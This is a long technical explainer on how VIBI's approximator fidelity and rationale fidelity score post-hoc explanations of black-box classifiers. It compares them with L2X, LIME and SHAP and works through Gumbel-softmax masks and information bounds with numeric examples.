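# Approximator Fidelity and Rationale Fidelity: Scoring Post-Hoc Explanations on Masked Inputs

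## What is scored, and what fidelity means

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output, produced without changing the model. People mostly want such explanations for black-box models, which they can use only by feeding in inputs and recording outputs. One common kind of explanation picks out a few parts of the input, such as five words of a text, as the reason for the output. A procedure can always pick five words, even if they don't account for the output, so its choice needs to be scored.

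Two such scores, approximator fidelity and rationale fidelity, come from VIBI (variational information bottleneck for interpretation), a method that Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*. Both measure how well a second neural network can reproduce the black box's output from a masked copy of the input, which is not quite what "fidelity" meant in earlier work.

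Two examples from the VIBI paper make the parts concrete. The first is a review of the gangster film *Bugsy*. Bang and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences such as text, to label film reviews as positive or negative. The *Bugsy* reviewer finds the gangsters too soft and the film only light entertainment, and the correct label is negative. The LSTM's output is positive. VIBI, set to pick five words, picks "enjoyable" and "exciting" among them. (In the review, "exciting" describes the real gangster and not the film.)

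The second example is a 28×28-pixel image of a handwritten 7, which a small image-recognition network has to tell apart from the other nine digits. VIBI picks four of the image's 49 patches, each 4×4 pixels. Some of them lie on the horizontal bar at the top, which a 1 lacks.

The word and the patch are chunks, units that the method selects or hides as a whole. A network called the explainer gives every chunk a probability of selection, and the k chunks with the highest probabilities form the rationale. Here k is five for the review and four for the digit. A second network, the approximator, receives the masked input and predicts the black box's output for the full input. Its target for the *Bugsy* review is therefore "positive", even though the LSTM was wrong. Bang and colleagues train the two networks together. They took much of this design from L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018)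 introduced in *Learning to Explain*. In L2X, an explainer already selects features separately for each input. VIBI adds a term that favors brief explanations to the training objective.

### Where the word comes from

The idea of fidelity is older than either method. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and grows a decision tree that approximates the network's answers. They claim that the trees keep a high level of fidelity to their networks and, separately, that the trees are comprehensible and accurate. Fidelity in this sense is a relation between a surrogate and the model it imitates, and it doesn't depend on whether either is right about the world.

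LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, narrowed the region where a surrogate must agree with the black box to the neighborhood of one input, because a simple surrogate is unlikely to match a large network everywhere. LIME makes altered copies of the input, records the black box's output on each, and fits a simple model (typically a linear one with few terms) to those records. *LIMIS* (2019), a later proposal for local surrogates, still uses "low fidelity" to mean that the explanations do not approximate the predictions well.

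A current formal version is the fidelity error that Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) use in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*. They write an input x as a list of yes/no features coded +1 and −1. The explanation is a list of weights w, at most k of them nonzero, whose weighted sum reproduces the black box's output at x exactly: w·x = f(x). The fidelity error is the average squared gap between surrogate and black box over inputs z near x:

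$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\tfrac{1}{4}\,(w \cdot z - f(z))^2\right]$$

The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ weights each input in proportion to $e^{-\sigma h}$, where h is the number of features in which the input differs from x. A large σ concentrates the test on inputs close to x, and σ = 0 gives all inputs equal weight.

This paper is useful here because it defines a second quantity, the relevance error, separately from the first. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan, and the explanation consists of the applicant's income and debt ratio. The relevance error is the probability that the model would refuse a randomly drawn applicant with the same income and debt ratio. In the paper's example, it is 2%. This measure uses the black box's own outputs rather than a surrogate's predictions, so it tests only whether the chosen features determine the black box's output.

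Koriche and colleagues prove that the relevance error is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the fidelity error. At any input z whose weighted sum equals w·x, the surrogate outputs f(x), so the gap between the surrogate and the black box is the change in the black box's output from x to z. The average gap over these inputs is at most the average gap over all inputs divided by the probability of drawing one of these inputs. They include every input that matches x on the k chosen features, and a random input from $\mathcal{D}$ matches x on those features with probability $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$.

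How tight the bound is depends heavily on σ. With k = 5 and σ = 3, the factor is about 1.3, so a fidelity error of 0.02 guarantees a relevance error below 0.03. With σ = 0, the factor is 32, and the same fidelity error guarantees only a relevance error of at most 0.64. The two errors also diverge in their experiments, where LIME sometimes reaches a lower fidelity error than their own methods but consistently has a higher relevance error.

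VIBI departs from this tradition in two ways. First, in TREPAN and LIME the surrogate is the explanation, and a person inspects its tree or weights. In VIBI the explanation is the mask, and the approximator is another neural network that nobody is meant to inspect. Bang and colleagues count this as an advantage, since an approximator that need not be simple can imitate the black box better. That is true, but the approximator's fidelity is then no longer the fidelity of what the user sees. Second, TREPAN's tree and its network answer the same query, whereas the LSTM gets the whole *Bugsy* review and VIBI's approximator gets only what the mask leaves of it. A disagreement can therefore mean that the approximator imitates the LSTM poorly or that the mask removed something the approximator needed.

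### Four questions about one explanation

At least four questions hide behind "is this explanation any good?", and the *Bugsy* review shows why they need separate answers.

- Is the black box right about the world? Here it is not: the review is negative.
- Does the approximator agree with the black box? It does if it also outputs "positive".
- Does the rationale suffice to predict the black box's output? That depends on whether the five words, without the rest of the review, settle that the LSTM will output "positive".
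- Did the black box use those chunks? That depends on what happened inside the LSTM when it processed the full text.

Accuracy and agreement are the easiest to distinguish. The LSTM is right on 87% of test reviews, so an approximator in perfect agreement with it would also be right on 87%. An approximator that correctly called the *Bugsy* review negative would score lower on agreement, because the LSTM got that review wrong. At a hypothetical agreement of 90%, the approximator's own accuracy could range from 77%, if every disagreement falls on a review that the LSTM got right, to 97%, if every disagreement falls on one of the LSTM's mistakes.

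A third black box in the VIBI paper predicts which immune-cell receptors bind to which protein fragments. It finds 79% of the true bindings in the database it learned from but only 40% in another. An approximator could faithfully copy its predictions on both databases, including its errors.

Agreement and sufficiency seem more closely related, because VIBI uses agreement as evidence of sufficiency. If the approximator can recover "positive" from five words, then those words carried enough information, provided that no other information got through. Failure is much weaker evidence that the words were insufficient, because the approximator might only have had too little training or never have seen inputs of that kind. Schneider and Vlachos (2020) point out in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* that an explanation that relies on an auxiliary model can lose fidelity because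 the auxiliary model is poor, and that readers may then blame the model being explained. Their own auxiliary model reconstructs images from a classifier's internal state. As a control, they train a reference model with the same architecture but independent of the classifier, and they attribute to the classifier only the differences between the two reconstructions. VIBI's two scores have no comparable control.

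The gap between sufficiency and use is the widest, and the VIBI paper does not address it. Bang and colleagues make a claim about use when they write that the LSTM got the *Bugsy* review wrong because the review contains positive words such as "enjoyable" and "exciting". But the same review calls the acting "all good" and the direction "very solid". Reviews with some praise tend to contain more, so a network trained on thousands of reviews could predict the LSTM's "positive" from "enjoyable" even if the LSTM's output had depended entirely on the remark about the direction.

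Likewise, the patches on the bar of the 7 may well be enough to separate it from a 1, but the recognition network may still have relied on the slant of the stem. Testing this would require changing the chunks in question and running the black box again, which neither fidelity score does. Both scores compare the approximator's prediction with the black box's output on the intact input.

Agreement between outputs also does not show that the two networks compute them the same way. A catalogue of explanation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) describes a stricter property for surrogates called internal fidelity, the similarity between the explanations of the two models' predictions. One way to measure it is to run an established attribution method on both models and count the top features they share. This tests the approximator better than matching labels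 does, but the result depends on the quality of the attribution method, which is itself a post-hoc explanation that needs scoring.

### What people find convincing

Whether an explanation makes sense to a person is a fifth question, separate from the other four. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Faithfulness in this sense belongs with the question of use. "Enjoyable" and "exciting" are very plausible reasons for a "positive" prediction, since a hurried person might make the same mistake, but their plausibility is not evidence about the LSTM.

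Schneider and Vlachos make a similar distinction between fidelity and interpretability. Their extreme case is an explanation that shows the user the unmodified input, which is perfectly easy to understand but reveals nothing about the model.

Bang and colleagues keep their human evaluation separate from the fidelity scores. They showed crowd workers five selected words and asked whether the review was positive, negative or neutral, then counted how often the answer matched the LSTM's output. But they used only reviews that the LSTM had labeled correctly. On those reviews the LSTM's output and the true sentiment are the same, so a worker who correctly guesses the sentiment from five well-chosen sentiment words scores a match however the LSTM reached its output. The *Bugsy* review, where the two differ, could not have been in the sample. For the digits, graduate students rated how well the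 highlighted patches captured the key characteristics of the numeral, which is a judgment about numerals more than about the network.

### The two scores

Approximator fidelity is how well the approximator predicts the black-box output from the softly masked input t\*, in which the mask shrinks the unselected chunks to small values without removing them. Rationale fidelity is how well the same approximator predicts that output from the strictly masked input t, which keeps only the k selected chunks and sets everything else to zero.

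The VIBI paper reports that VIBI and L2X had similar approximator fidelity, so it also compares them on rationale fidelity. L2X is VIBI with the weight on the brevity term set to zero, so the similar scores gave little sign that the new term had any effect.

They also give a reason that does not depend on which method scores higher. In t\*, the unselected words are still faintly present, so information can pass to the approximator through what they call "a narrow crack". The LSTM's input has room for 750 words, of which the rationale keeps five. Faint traces of several hundred others might be enough to reveal the LSTM's output. Approximator fidelity would credit the explanation for this leaked information, which rationale fidelity prevents from getting through.

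Both scores predate the 2021 conference paper. They appear in the version that Bang, Xie and colleagues (2019) posted under the same title in October 2019, with definitions in the supplement. The first version, *Explaining a black-box using Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (2019), dates from February 2019. Its abstract mentions fidelity only as a single quality, so it is unclear from the abstract whether that version included the second score.

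## Training the explainer and the approximator

The explainer and the approximator used for both scores are trained in the same run, so the training objective affects both which chunks the explainer selects and the network later used to score that selection. The central quantity in the objective is mutual information.

### Mutual information and the L2X objective

The mutual information between two quantities A and B is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

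$$I(A;B)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}\right]$$

The mutual information between A and B is zero when they are independent. Suppose that the film-review LSTM outputs "positive" on half of all reviews, and that half of all rationales contain a word of praise. The output is "positive" 90% of the time when the rationale contains such a word and 10% of the time when it doesn't. A person who knows nothing about a review has one bit of uncertainty about the LSTM's output. Learning whether the rationale contains praise reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

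L2X looks for the explainer whose selected features carry the most information about the black box's output. If S is the set of k features selected for an input X, and Y is the black box's output, the objective in *Learning to Explain* is

$$\max_{\mathcal{E}}\; I(X_S;Y)\quad\text{with } S\sim\mathcal{E}(X)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the explainer and $X_S$ the part of the input that it selects. The paper proves that the best explainer picks, for each input x, the set S that minimizes the expected value of $\log 1/P(Y\mid x_S)$. In other words, it picks the features from which the black box's actual output was most predictable.

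The probability $P(Y\mid x_S)$ averages the black box's outputs over all inputs that share the selected features. The objective therefore rewards selecting features that are sufficient to predict the black box's output across those inputs, whether or not the black box uses them.

### Where the approximator comes in

Nobody can compute $P(Y\mid x_S)$ for a realistic black box, since that would take an average over every review that contains the same five words. L2X replaces it with a guess Q, which a neural network supplies. This network is the approximator. Mutual information splits into two parts, and the replacement turns an equation into a lower bound:

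$$I(X_S;Y)=H(Y)+\mathbb{E}[\log P(Y\mid X_S)]\;\ge\; H(Y)+\mathbb{E}[\log Q(Y\mid X_S)]$$

H(Y) is the entropy of the black box's outputs, the uncertainty about them before anyone sees the input. Training can't change it, so only the second term matters. The inequality holds because no forecast has a better average log score than the true probabilities. In the example above, an approximator that gives 80% where the true figure is 90% yields a bound of 0.48 bits instead of 0.53. The 0.05-bit difference comes from the approximator's error, not from a lack of information in the rationale.

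In principle, each set S needs its own Q. There are 211,876 ways to choose four patches out of 49, and about two trillion ways to choose five words out of 750. L2X uses a single network for all the sets. The network always receives a full-size input, with zeros in place of the unselected features. For text, the zeros replace each unselected word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. The training target is the black box's full set of class probabilities, so the approximator learns the black box's confidence as well as its top label.

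VIBI keeps this arrangement. Its explainer ends in a softmax, which turns the scores for an input's chunks into positive selection probabilities that sum to one. The approximator can have any architecture. Bang and colleagues use a convolutional network to approximate an LSTM black box for film reviews, and a copy of the black box's own architecture for the immune-cell model. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022), which used VIBI as a baseline, got its highest accuracies with an LSTM approximator on film reviews and news articles, and with a convolutional one on a hate-speech dataset. How much of the available information is reflected in the bound therefore depends partly on the choice of approximator, which has nothing to do with the explanation.

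### VIBI's extra term

VIBI adds a penalty on how much the masked input reveals about the full input:

$$I(t,y)-\beta\,I(x,t)$$

Here x is the input, y the black box's output, z the mask, and t = x ⊙ z the input multiplied by the mask chunk by chunk. The first term rewards sufficiency. The second is meant to reward brevity, and β ≥ 0 sets its weight. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed this trade-off in 2000 as the information bottleneck, and *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) made it trainable for neural networks by using a lower bound on the whole objective.

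To explain why an explanation with a fixed number of words still needs a brevity term, Bang and colleagues give the example of a review that repeats "great" many times. The explanations "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking" are equally short, but the first is redundant. They argue that the first also has more mutual information with the review, so the penalty would steer the explainer to the second. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of mutual information. A second "great" adds little to what the first already revealed about the review, so the repeated pair should normally carry less information about it than two different words, and the penalty would then favor the repetition.

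The term that VIBI actually trains on is different again, because I(x,t) is as hard to compute as I(t,y). For I(t,y), the bound is the one from L2X, with the approximator q(y|t) in the role of Q. For I(x,t), the derivation takes two steps:

$$I(x,t)\;\le\; I(x,z)+H(x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)+H(x)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are equal. Here it compares the explainer's distribution over masks for one input, p(z|x), with a fixed distribution r(z), the prior, which is the same for every input. H(x) is the entropy of the inputs. Since it is a constant, training ignores it. Putting the two bounds together gives the quantity that VIBI maximizes:

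$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y\mid t)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)$$

With β = 0 the second term vanishes and the objective is that of L2X.

The first step of the bound on I(x,t) is valid but too loose to constrain I(x,t). For discrete inputs such as text, I(x,t) is already at most H(x), because a masked copy of a review can't contain more information about the review than the review itself does, and the right-hand side of the bound never falls below H(x). For example, a mask that always keeps the first five words doesn't depend on the review, so I(x,z) is zero and a suitable prior makes the penalty zero too, but the approximator still receives five words of every review. Limiting I(x,z) limits what gets through in the original bottleneck for neural networks, where z is the compressed message, but in VIBI z only determines which parts of x get through.

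So the penalty is better understood as a limit on how much the choice of chunks varies with the input. Checking whether it keeps that choice from revealing the answer requires a separate test. The penalty can't directly measure redundancy such as "great, great", because the words themselves don't appear in it.

The penalty's effect depends on the prior r(z), which Bang and colleagues don't specify. They ask only that it give the divergence an analytical form. A uniform prior would be the obvious choice. Suppose an explainer gives four chunks the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. For a single draw, the divergence from the uniform distribution is 0.24 (in natural-log units). At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.024, about as much as the objective gains when the approximator raises its probability for the right output from 0.90 to 0.92. At β = 0.01 the penalty offsets a rise from 0.900 to 0.902.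 If all four chunks get the same probability, the penalty is zero. With this prior, the term would therefore favor giving chunks similar probabilities, whichever of them matter, and the user would still set the length of the explanation through k.

Bang and colleagues searched over seven values of β from 0 to 100 and five temperatures τ from 0.1 to 1 (τ controls the softness of the mask). Their final model's settings, marked only by bold type, are β = 0.01, τ = 0.7 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. But their main table of fidelity scores and the study in which students rated the digit explanations both use β = 0.1. They chose the settings with the best fidelity score on validation data but don't say which of the two fidelity scores they used. In a later comparison, *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* tuned β between 0.1 and 2.0, a range that excludes 0.01.

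### Why hard selection blocks training

Neural networks learn from gradients. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates how a tiny change would alter the objective, then moves the weight in the direction that helps. Choosing the top k chunks makes this calculation uninformative. With the four chunks above and k = 2, the explainer keeps the first two. If a small change in its weights raises the second chunk's probability from 0.30 to 0.31, it still keeps the same two, so the approximator receives the same input, the objective (leaving the penalty aside) doesn't change, and the gradient is zero. The input changes only when the third chunk overtakes the second, and then it changes abruptly. Neither case provides a direction in which to adjust the explainer's probabilities.

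Averaging over all possible selections would restore a usable gradient, because the average changes smoothly with the probabilities, but two trillion selections per review are too many to average over. One can instead estimate the gradient from random selections, with a family of methods known as REINFORCE, or avoid selection and weight every chunk by a smooth function of the input. *Learning to Explain* mentions both but uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, on the grounds that it has lower variance than REINFORCE in practice and encourages masks that are close to all-or-nothing.

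The trick relies on a change in where the randomness sits. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), one of the papers that introduced it, notes that automatic differentiation works without further effort if a random quantity can be rewritten as a deterministic function of the network's parameters and some noise from a fixed distribution. Once the noise is drawn, it is just another input. VIBI and L2X build their masks this way:

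1. For each chunk j, draw a number $e_j$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and convert it to Gumbel noise, $g_j=-\log(-\log e_j)$. A draw of 0.72, for example, gives noise of about 1.1.
2. Add the noise to the log of the chunk's selection probability, divide by the temperature τ, and apply the softmax across all d chunks:

$$c_j=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\exp\big((\log p_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}$$

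3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are k such vectors.
4. For each chunk, take the largest of its k values. The result is the relaxed mask z\*.

Because $g_j$ is Gumbel noise, chunk j has the largest value of $\log p_j+g_j$ with probability exactly $p_j$. Each softmax vector is thus a smoothed version of one random draw from the explainer's distribution, and τ sets the amount of smoothing.

### One mask, step by step

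The table follows the four chunks through the procedure with k = 2 and τ = 0.7, for two particular draws of noise.

| | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Chunk 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection probability p | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| log p | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.90 | −3.00 |
| First noise | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| First softmax vector | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Second noise | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
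| Second softmax vector | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Relaxed mask z\* | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Hard mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For chunk 2 in the first draw, the sum of log probability and noise is −0.30. Dividing by 0.7 gives −0.43, and the exponential of that is 0.65. The four exponentials add up to 1.21, so chunk 2 gets 0.65/1.21, or 0.53. The noise has put it ahead of chunk 1 in this draw. In the second draw, chunk 1 has by far the highest value. The maximum then keeps the higher of each chunk's two values.

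The hard mask needs no noise. Once training is over, the explainer ranks the chunks by p and keeps the top two.

Unlike the hard mask, the relaxed mask responds to small changes in the explainer's weights. If the explainer raises the weight of chunk 2 by a tenth relative to the others and the noise stays the same, chunk 2's mask value rises from 0.53 to 0.57. This slightly changes the approximator's input and its prediction, so the explainer receives a gradient.

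Temperature decides how much of the unselected chunks remains. The same noise gives these masks:

| τ | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Chunk 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The zeros in the first row are rounded from values below one hundred-millionth. *Learning to Explain* fixes τ at 0.1 in all its experiments, so L2X as first published trained on masks that were often nearly hard. VIBI's τ of 0.7 produces much softer masks. It is unclear how soft L2X's masks were in the comparison with VIBI, because Bang and colleagues tuned L2X over the same range of settings as their own method and list no separate temperature for it.

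### What the approximator has practiced on

The bounds above apply to t, the input under a hard mask, but during training the predictions are computed from t\*, the input under a relaxed mask. By the same argument, the expected value of log q(y|t\*) is a lower bound on the information in t\*, up to the constant H(y), but it does not bound the information in t.

For text, the two can differ greatly. Multiplying a word's embedding by 0.02 shrinks it but leaves its direction unchanged, and the direction is usually enough to identify the word. In principle, t\* therefore contains the entire review whichever words the explainer weights most. Training pushes the explainer toward informative words only because, in practice, networks use strong signals more easily than faint ones. The strength of that push depends on τ and on how well the approximator learns to read faint inputs, and joint training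 gives it many to learn from.

The relaxed masks also vary in ways the hard mask does not. Steps 3 and 4 make k independent picks, and two picks can land on the same chunk. With the probabilities in the example, this happens 36.5% of the time, and the mask then tends to have one dominant chunk instead of two. The picks match the pair that the hard mask keeps only 30% of the time, and in the remaining 33.5% of cases they form a different pair. Much of the time, the approximator is therefore trained to predict the output from selections that would never serve as the explanation.

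Even when a relaxed mask favors the right pair, it is weaker than the hard mask. In the worked case, its values add up to 1.50, while those of the hard mask add up to 2. For any k above one, the values of a relaxed mask add up to less than k. During training, the approximator never receives selected chunks at full strength with all the others at exactly zero, but it receives only inputs of this kind when someone measures rationale fidelity.

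## Computing the two scores step by step

Both scores count how often the approximator agrees with the black box's output on the intact input, not with the true label. In the supplement to the VIBI paper, Bang and colleagues give the procedure for each score. It begins the same way for both:

1. Run the black box on the intact input and record its output y.
2. Run the explainer on the same input to get a selection probability for every chunk.

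For approximator fidelity, it continues:

3. Draw Gumbel noise, build a relaxed mask and multiply the input by it to get t\*.
4. Run the approximator on t\* and record its score for each class.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 12 sets of scores, average them, and take the class with the highest average.

For rationale fidelity, it is shorter:

3. Set the mask to 1 for the k chunks with the highest selection probabilities and to 0 for the rest, and multiply the input by it to get t.
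4. Run the approximator once on t and take the class with the highest score.

Written out, with q(c|·) for the approximator's score for class c, the two predictions are

$$\hat y_{t^*}=\arg\max_c\;\frac{1}{12}\sum_{l=1}^{12} q\big(c\mid x\odot z^{*(l)}\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat y_{t}=\arg\max_c\; q\big(c\mid x\odot z\big)$$

Each score is then the percentage of inputs on which the prediction equals y. Rationale fidelity involves no random numbers, so measuring it again on the same networks gives the same score. Approximator fidelity changes slightly with each new noise sample.

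It is unclear whether step 5 averages the class probabilities or their logarithms. The approximator's last layer returns the logarithms, and Bang and colleagues write only that they average the "prediction scores". Averaging the logarithms gives a single confident draw much more influence. Suppose that 11 draws give "positive" a probability of 0.55 and the twelfth gives it 0.001. The average probability is 0.504, so the prediction is "positive", but averaging the logarithms makes it "negative". Although such cases are probably rare, anyone who recomputes the score has to choose one of the two methods.

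### Accuracy, F1 and a graded alternative

Bang and colleagues call the percentage of matching labels "accuracy". They also report the F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for a given class. Suppose the LSTM labels 50 of 100 reviews positive, and the approximator labels 40 positive, including 35 of the LSTM's 50. The two also agree on 45 negatives, so accuracy is 80%. For the positive class, precision is 35/40, recall is 35/50, and F1 is about 0.78.

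For "negative", the same predictions give an F1 of 0.82. Readers therefore need to know which class an F1 score refers to, or how it was averaged over classes, but the supplement doesn't specify this. The choice matters most when the approximator favors one class. In this example, an approximator that always outputs "positive" gets an F1 of 0.67 for that class, but an average of only 0.33 over both classes.

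Accuracy and F1 both ignore how confident the two networks are. If the black box gives "positive" 99% and the approximator gives it 51%, the labels are the same and the prediction counts as a full match. If the figures are 51% and 49%, it counts as a miss, although the two networks nearly agree. An independent re-implementation of VIBI by the GitHub user willisk instead displays the fit on the top k chunks as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the distance between two probability distributions. With base-2 logarithms, this comes to 0.73 for the first pair and above 0.999 for the second. VIBI's approximator learns from the black box's probabilities during training, so a graded score is closer to what it was trained to match.

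### From t\* to t

Bang and colleagues treat high rationale fidelity as a sign that the selected chunks account for much of the approximator fidelity. That interpretation would be safe if t differed from t\* only in lacking the unselected chunks, but t also differs in several other ways.

The relaxed mask from the four-chunk example, (0.89, 0.53, 0.05, 0.02), illustrates two of the changes. In this illustration, every chunk has the value 1, and the approximator is a weighted sum with weights 0.5, 0.5, −20 and 0. It predicts "positive" when the sum is above zero and "negative" when it is below. The table goes from t\* to t in two stages.

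| Approximator's input | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Chunk 4 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t\* | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.29 |
| Unselected chunks set to 0 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | +0.71 |
| t | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1.00 |

With unrounded mask values, the first sum is −0.31. On t\*, chunk 3 contributes −20 × 0.05 = −1.0, which outweighs the combined contribution of the two selected chunks. The prediction is "negative" on t\* and "positive" on t.

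If the black box's output was "negative", approximator fidelity counts a match here, but the match comes entirely from a chunk that the user never sees. Both chunks in the rationale count toward "positive". Rationale fidelity is meant to prevent this leak. If the output was "positive", the same leak makes the approximator disagree with the black box on t\*, so leaks can also make approximator fidelity too low.

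In a purely linear approximator, a weight of −20 would badly distort the output whenever the explainer selected chunk 3. A neural network can avoid that problem because its response to an input can rise steeply at first and then level off, so it could respond strongly to a faint chunk without responding too strongly to the same chunk at full strength.

The last row of the table involves no leak. Going from the second row to the third only brightens the selected chunks, but this can also flip a prediction. If the approximator has a constant term of −0.85 and no weight on chunk 3, the sum is 0.71 − 0.85 = −0.14 on t\* and 1.00 − 0.85 = +0.15 on t. In this case the approximator learned its threshold on inputs that were always somewhat dim, and the hard mask makes the input bright enough to exceed it.

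The same effect can occur in real approximators. In a network of ReLU units (which pass on positive values and block negative ones) without constant terms, scaling the whole input by one positive factor would leave the winning class unchanged. But the hard mask scales the input unevenly, increasing chunk 1 by 12% and chunk 2 by 89%. Trained networks also normally have constant terms, so even uniform scaling can change their winning class.

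The hard mask t also replaces a random selection with a fixed one. The relaxed mask t\* depends on a random draw, which can pick a chunk outside the top k and give it a large value. In the four-chunk example, 36% of relaxed masks pick chunk 3 or chunk 4 at least once, while t always excludes both. Bang and colleagues describe t\* as setting the chunks outside the top k to "small, non-zero values", which is true of the mask in the table but not of masks that pick chunk 3 or 4.

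t\* often shows fewer than k chunks because the same chunk can be picked more than once. When an explainer gives 49 patches equal probability, four picks land on four different patches 88% of the time. Repeats are far more common when the explainer concentrates its probability on a few patches. Suppose it gives four patches 95% of the probability in equal shares and spreads the remaining 5% over the other 45. The four picks then cover 2.8 different patches on average, and they match the four patches of the hard mask only 8% of the time. So even when an explainer strongly favors four patches equally, its approximator trains mostly on two or three of them at a time.

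This last change could help or hurt the approximator on t. It receives more evidence than it usually did in training, which should make its task easier, but it was rarely trained on this combination.

In the raw MNIST files, black pixels have the value 0, which the mask also gives to hidden pixels. Unless the images are rescaled before they reach the approximator, it can't distinguish a selected patch that is entirely black from a hidden one. If one of four selected patches is black, the user can see that it is empty and may learn something from that, but the approximator gets only the contents of the other three.

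### What twelve draws add

Approximator fidelity averages over 12 relaxed masks, each with its own selection, whereas rationale fidelity uses a single mask. The following calculations, also illustrative, show how much of the input the 12 masks can cover together.

Take an image with 49 patches, k = 4 and an explainer that gives all patches the same probability. Twelve masks with four picks each make 48 picks. A given patch escapes all of them with probability (48/49)⁴⁸, or 37%. The expected number of different patches among the picks is therefore

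$$49\left(1-\left(\tfrac{48}{49}\right)^{48}\right)\approx 31$$

The approximator's averaged prediction can depend on about 31 patches at substantial strength, not counting any faint traces, while the explanation consists of four.

When the explanation for a film review is one sentence, each mask requires only one pick. If the explainer gives equal weight to all 15 sentences that the LSTM reads, 12 picks cover between eight and nine different sentences on average, more than half of the review.

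When a confident explainer puts 95% of the probability on four patches, as above, the 12 masks pick only about six different patches. In the four-chunk example, which lies between these extremes, chunk 3 has a 98% probability of being picked in at least one of the 12 masks, and chunk 4 has a 71% probability. A chunk that appears in only one mask can influence only one of the 12 predictions, so it has little effect by itself, but many such chunks have a larger combined effect when they shift the predictions in the same direction.

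Averaging helps even when no single draw contains more information than the hard mask does. If each draw independently gave the right label 70% of the time, a majority vote of 12 would be right 92% of the time (with ties broken at random). This overstates the gain, because all 12 draws come from the same image and the same approximator, so their errors will tend to coincide. Some gain is still likely, and it does not apply to rationale fidelity. Averaging probabilities guarantees a weaker result, that the log score of the averaged prediction is at least as high as the average log score of the 12 separate ones, because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms.

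The size of this advantage depends on the explainer, and therefore indirectly on β, because VIBI's extra term can even out the selection probabilities (willisk also describes this effect in the notes to the code). A large β could make the probabilities so similar that tiny differences determine which chunks make up the hard mask, while the 12 draws cover more of the input. Approximator fidelity might then stay high even though the rationale had become almost arbitrary, so rationale fidelity would be the better guide.

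### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps got their scores

Bang and colleagues also report approximator fidelity for LIME, SHAP and saliency maps. None of these methods trains a network to read masked inputs, but each contains a simple approximation of the black box near the input being explained. Bang and colleagues restrict that approximation to the selected chunks and compare its prediction with the black box's output. They report no rationale fidelity for these three methods. They score L2X exactly as they score VIBI because it has its own neural approximator.

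To select chunks, they average the attribution scores of the features in each chunk, such as the 16 pixels of a patch, and keep the k chunks with the highest averages. They mention taking absolute values here, which would create an odd mismatch. A patch in which half the pixels have an attribution of +3 and half have −3 would rank near the top with an average of 3, but would contribute zero to a sum of attributions.

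LIME approximates the black box with a linear model fitted to altered copies of the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, create the copies by switching off random parts of the input and give more weight to copies that resemble the original. The Lasso method then picks K features, and a least-squares fit sets their weights. LIME explains each class separately, so it takes ten linear models to predict a digit's label, which can then be compared with the black box's. Bang and colleagues don't specify whether the ten models must use the same four patches. If each can use different patches, the prediction could depend on up to 40 of the 49.

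SHAP is also additive. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give each feature i an attribution φᵢ, which is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature becomes known, taken over all orders in which the features could become known. Their approximation is

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. One of the conditions that they impose is local accuracy: with all features present, g must equal the black box's output f(x). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent taxonomy of such methods, writes the same condition as g(1) = f(x). Even the sampled version of SHAP has it built in as a constraint.

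The full SHAP approximation would therefore agree with the black box on every input. It would score 100% whether or not its attributions were of any use to a reader. A lower score can only arise because Bang and colleagues drop all but the selected terms. They call SHAP's approximator sparse, but Lundberg and Lee show that the fitting procedure must include no penalty on complexity if it is to satisfy their conditions. (The equation that Bang and colleagues cite for this approximator describes a property of a different method, DeepLIFT.)

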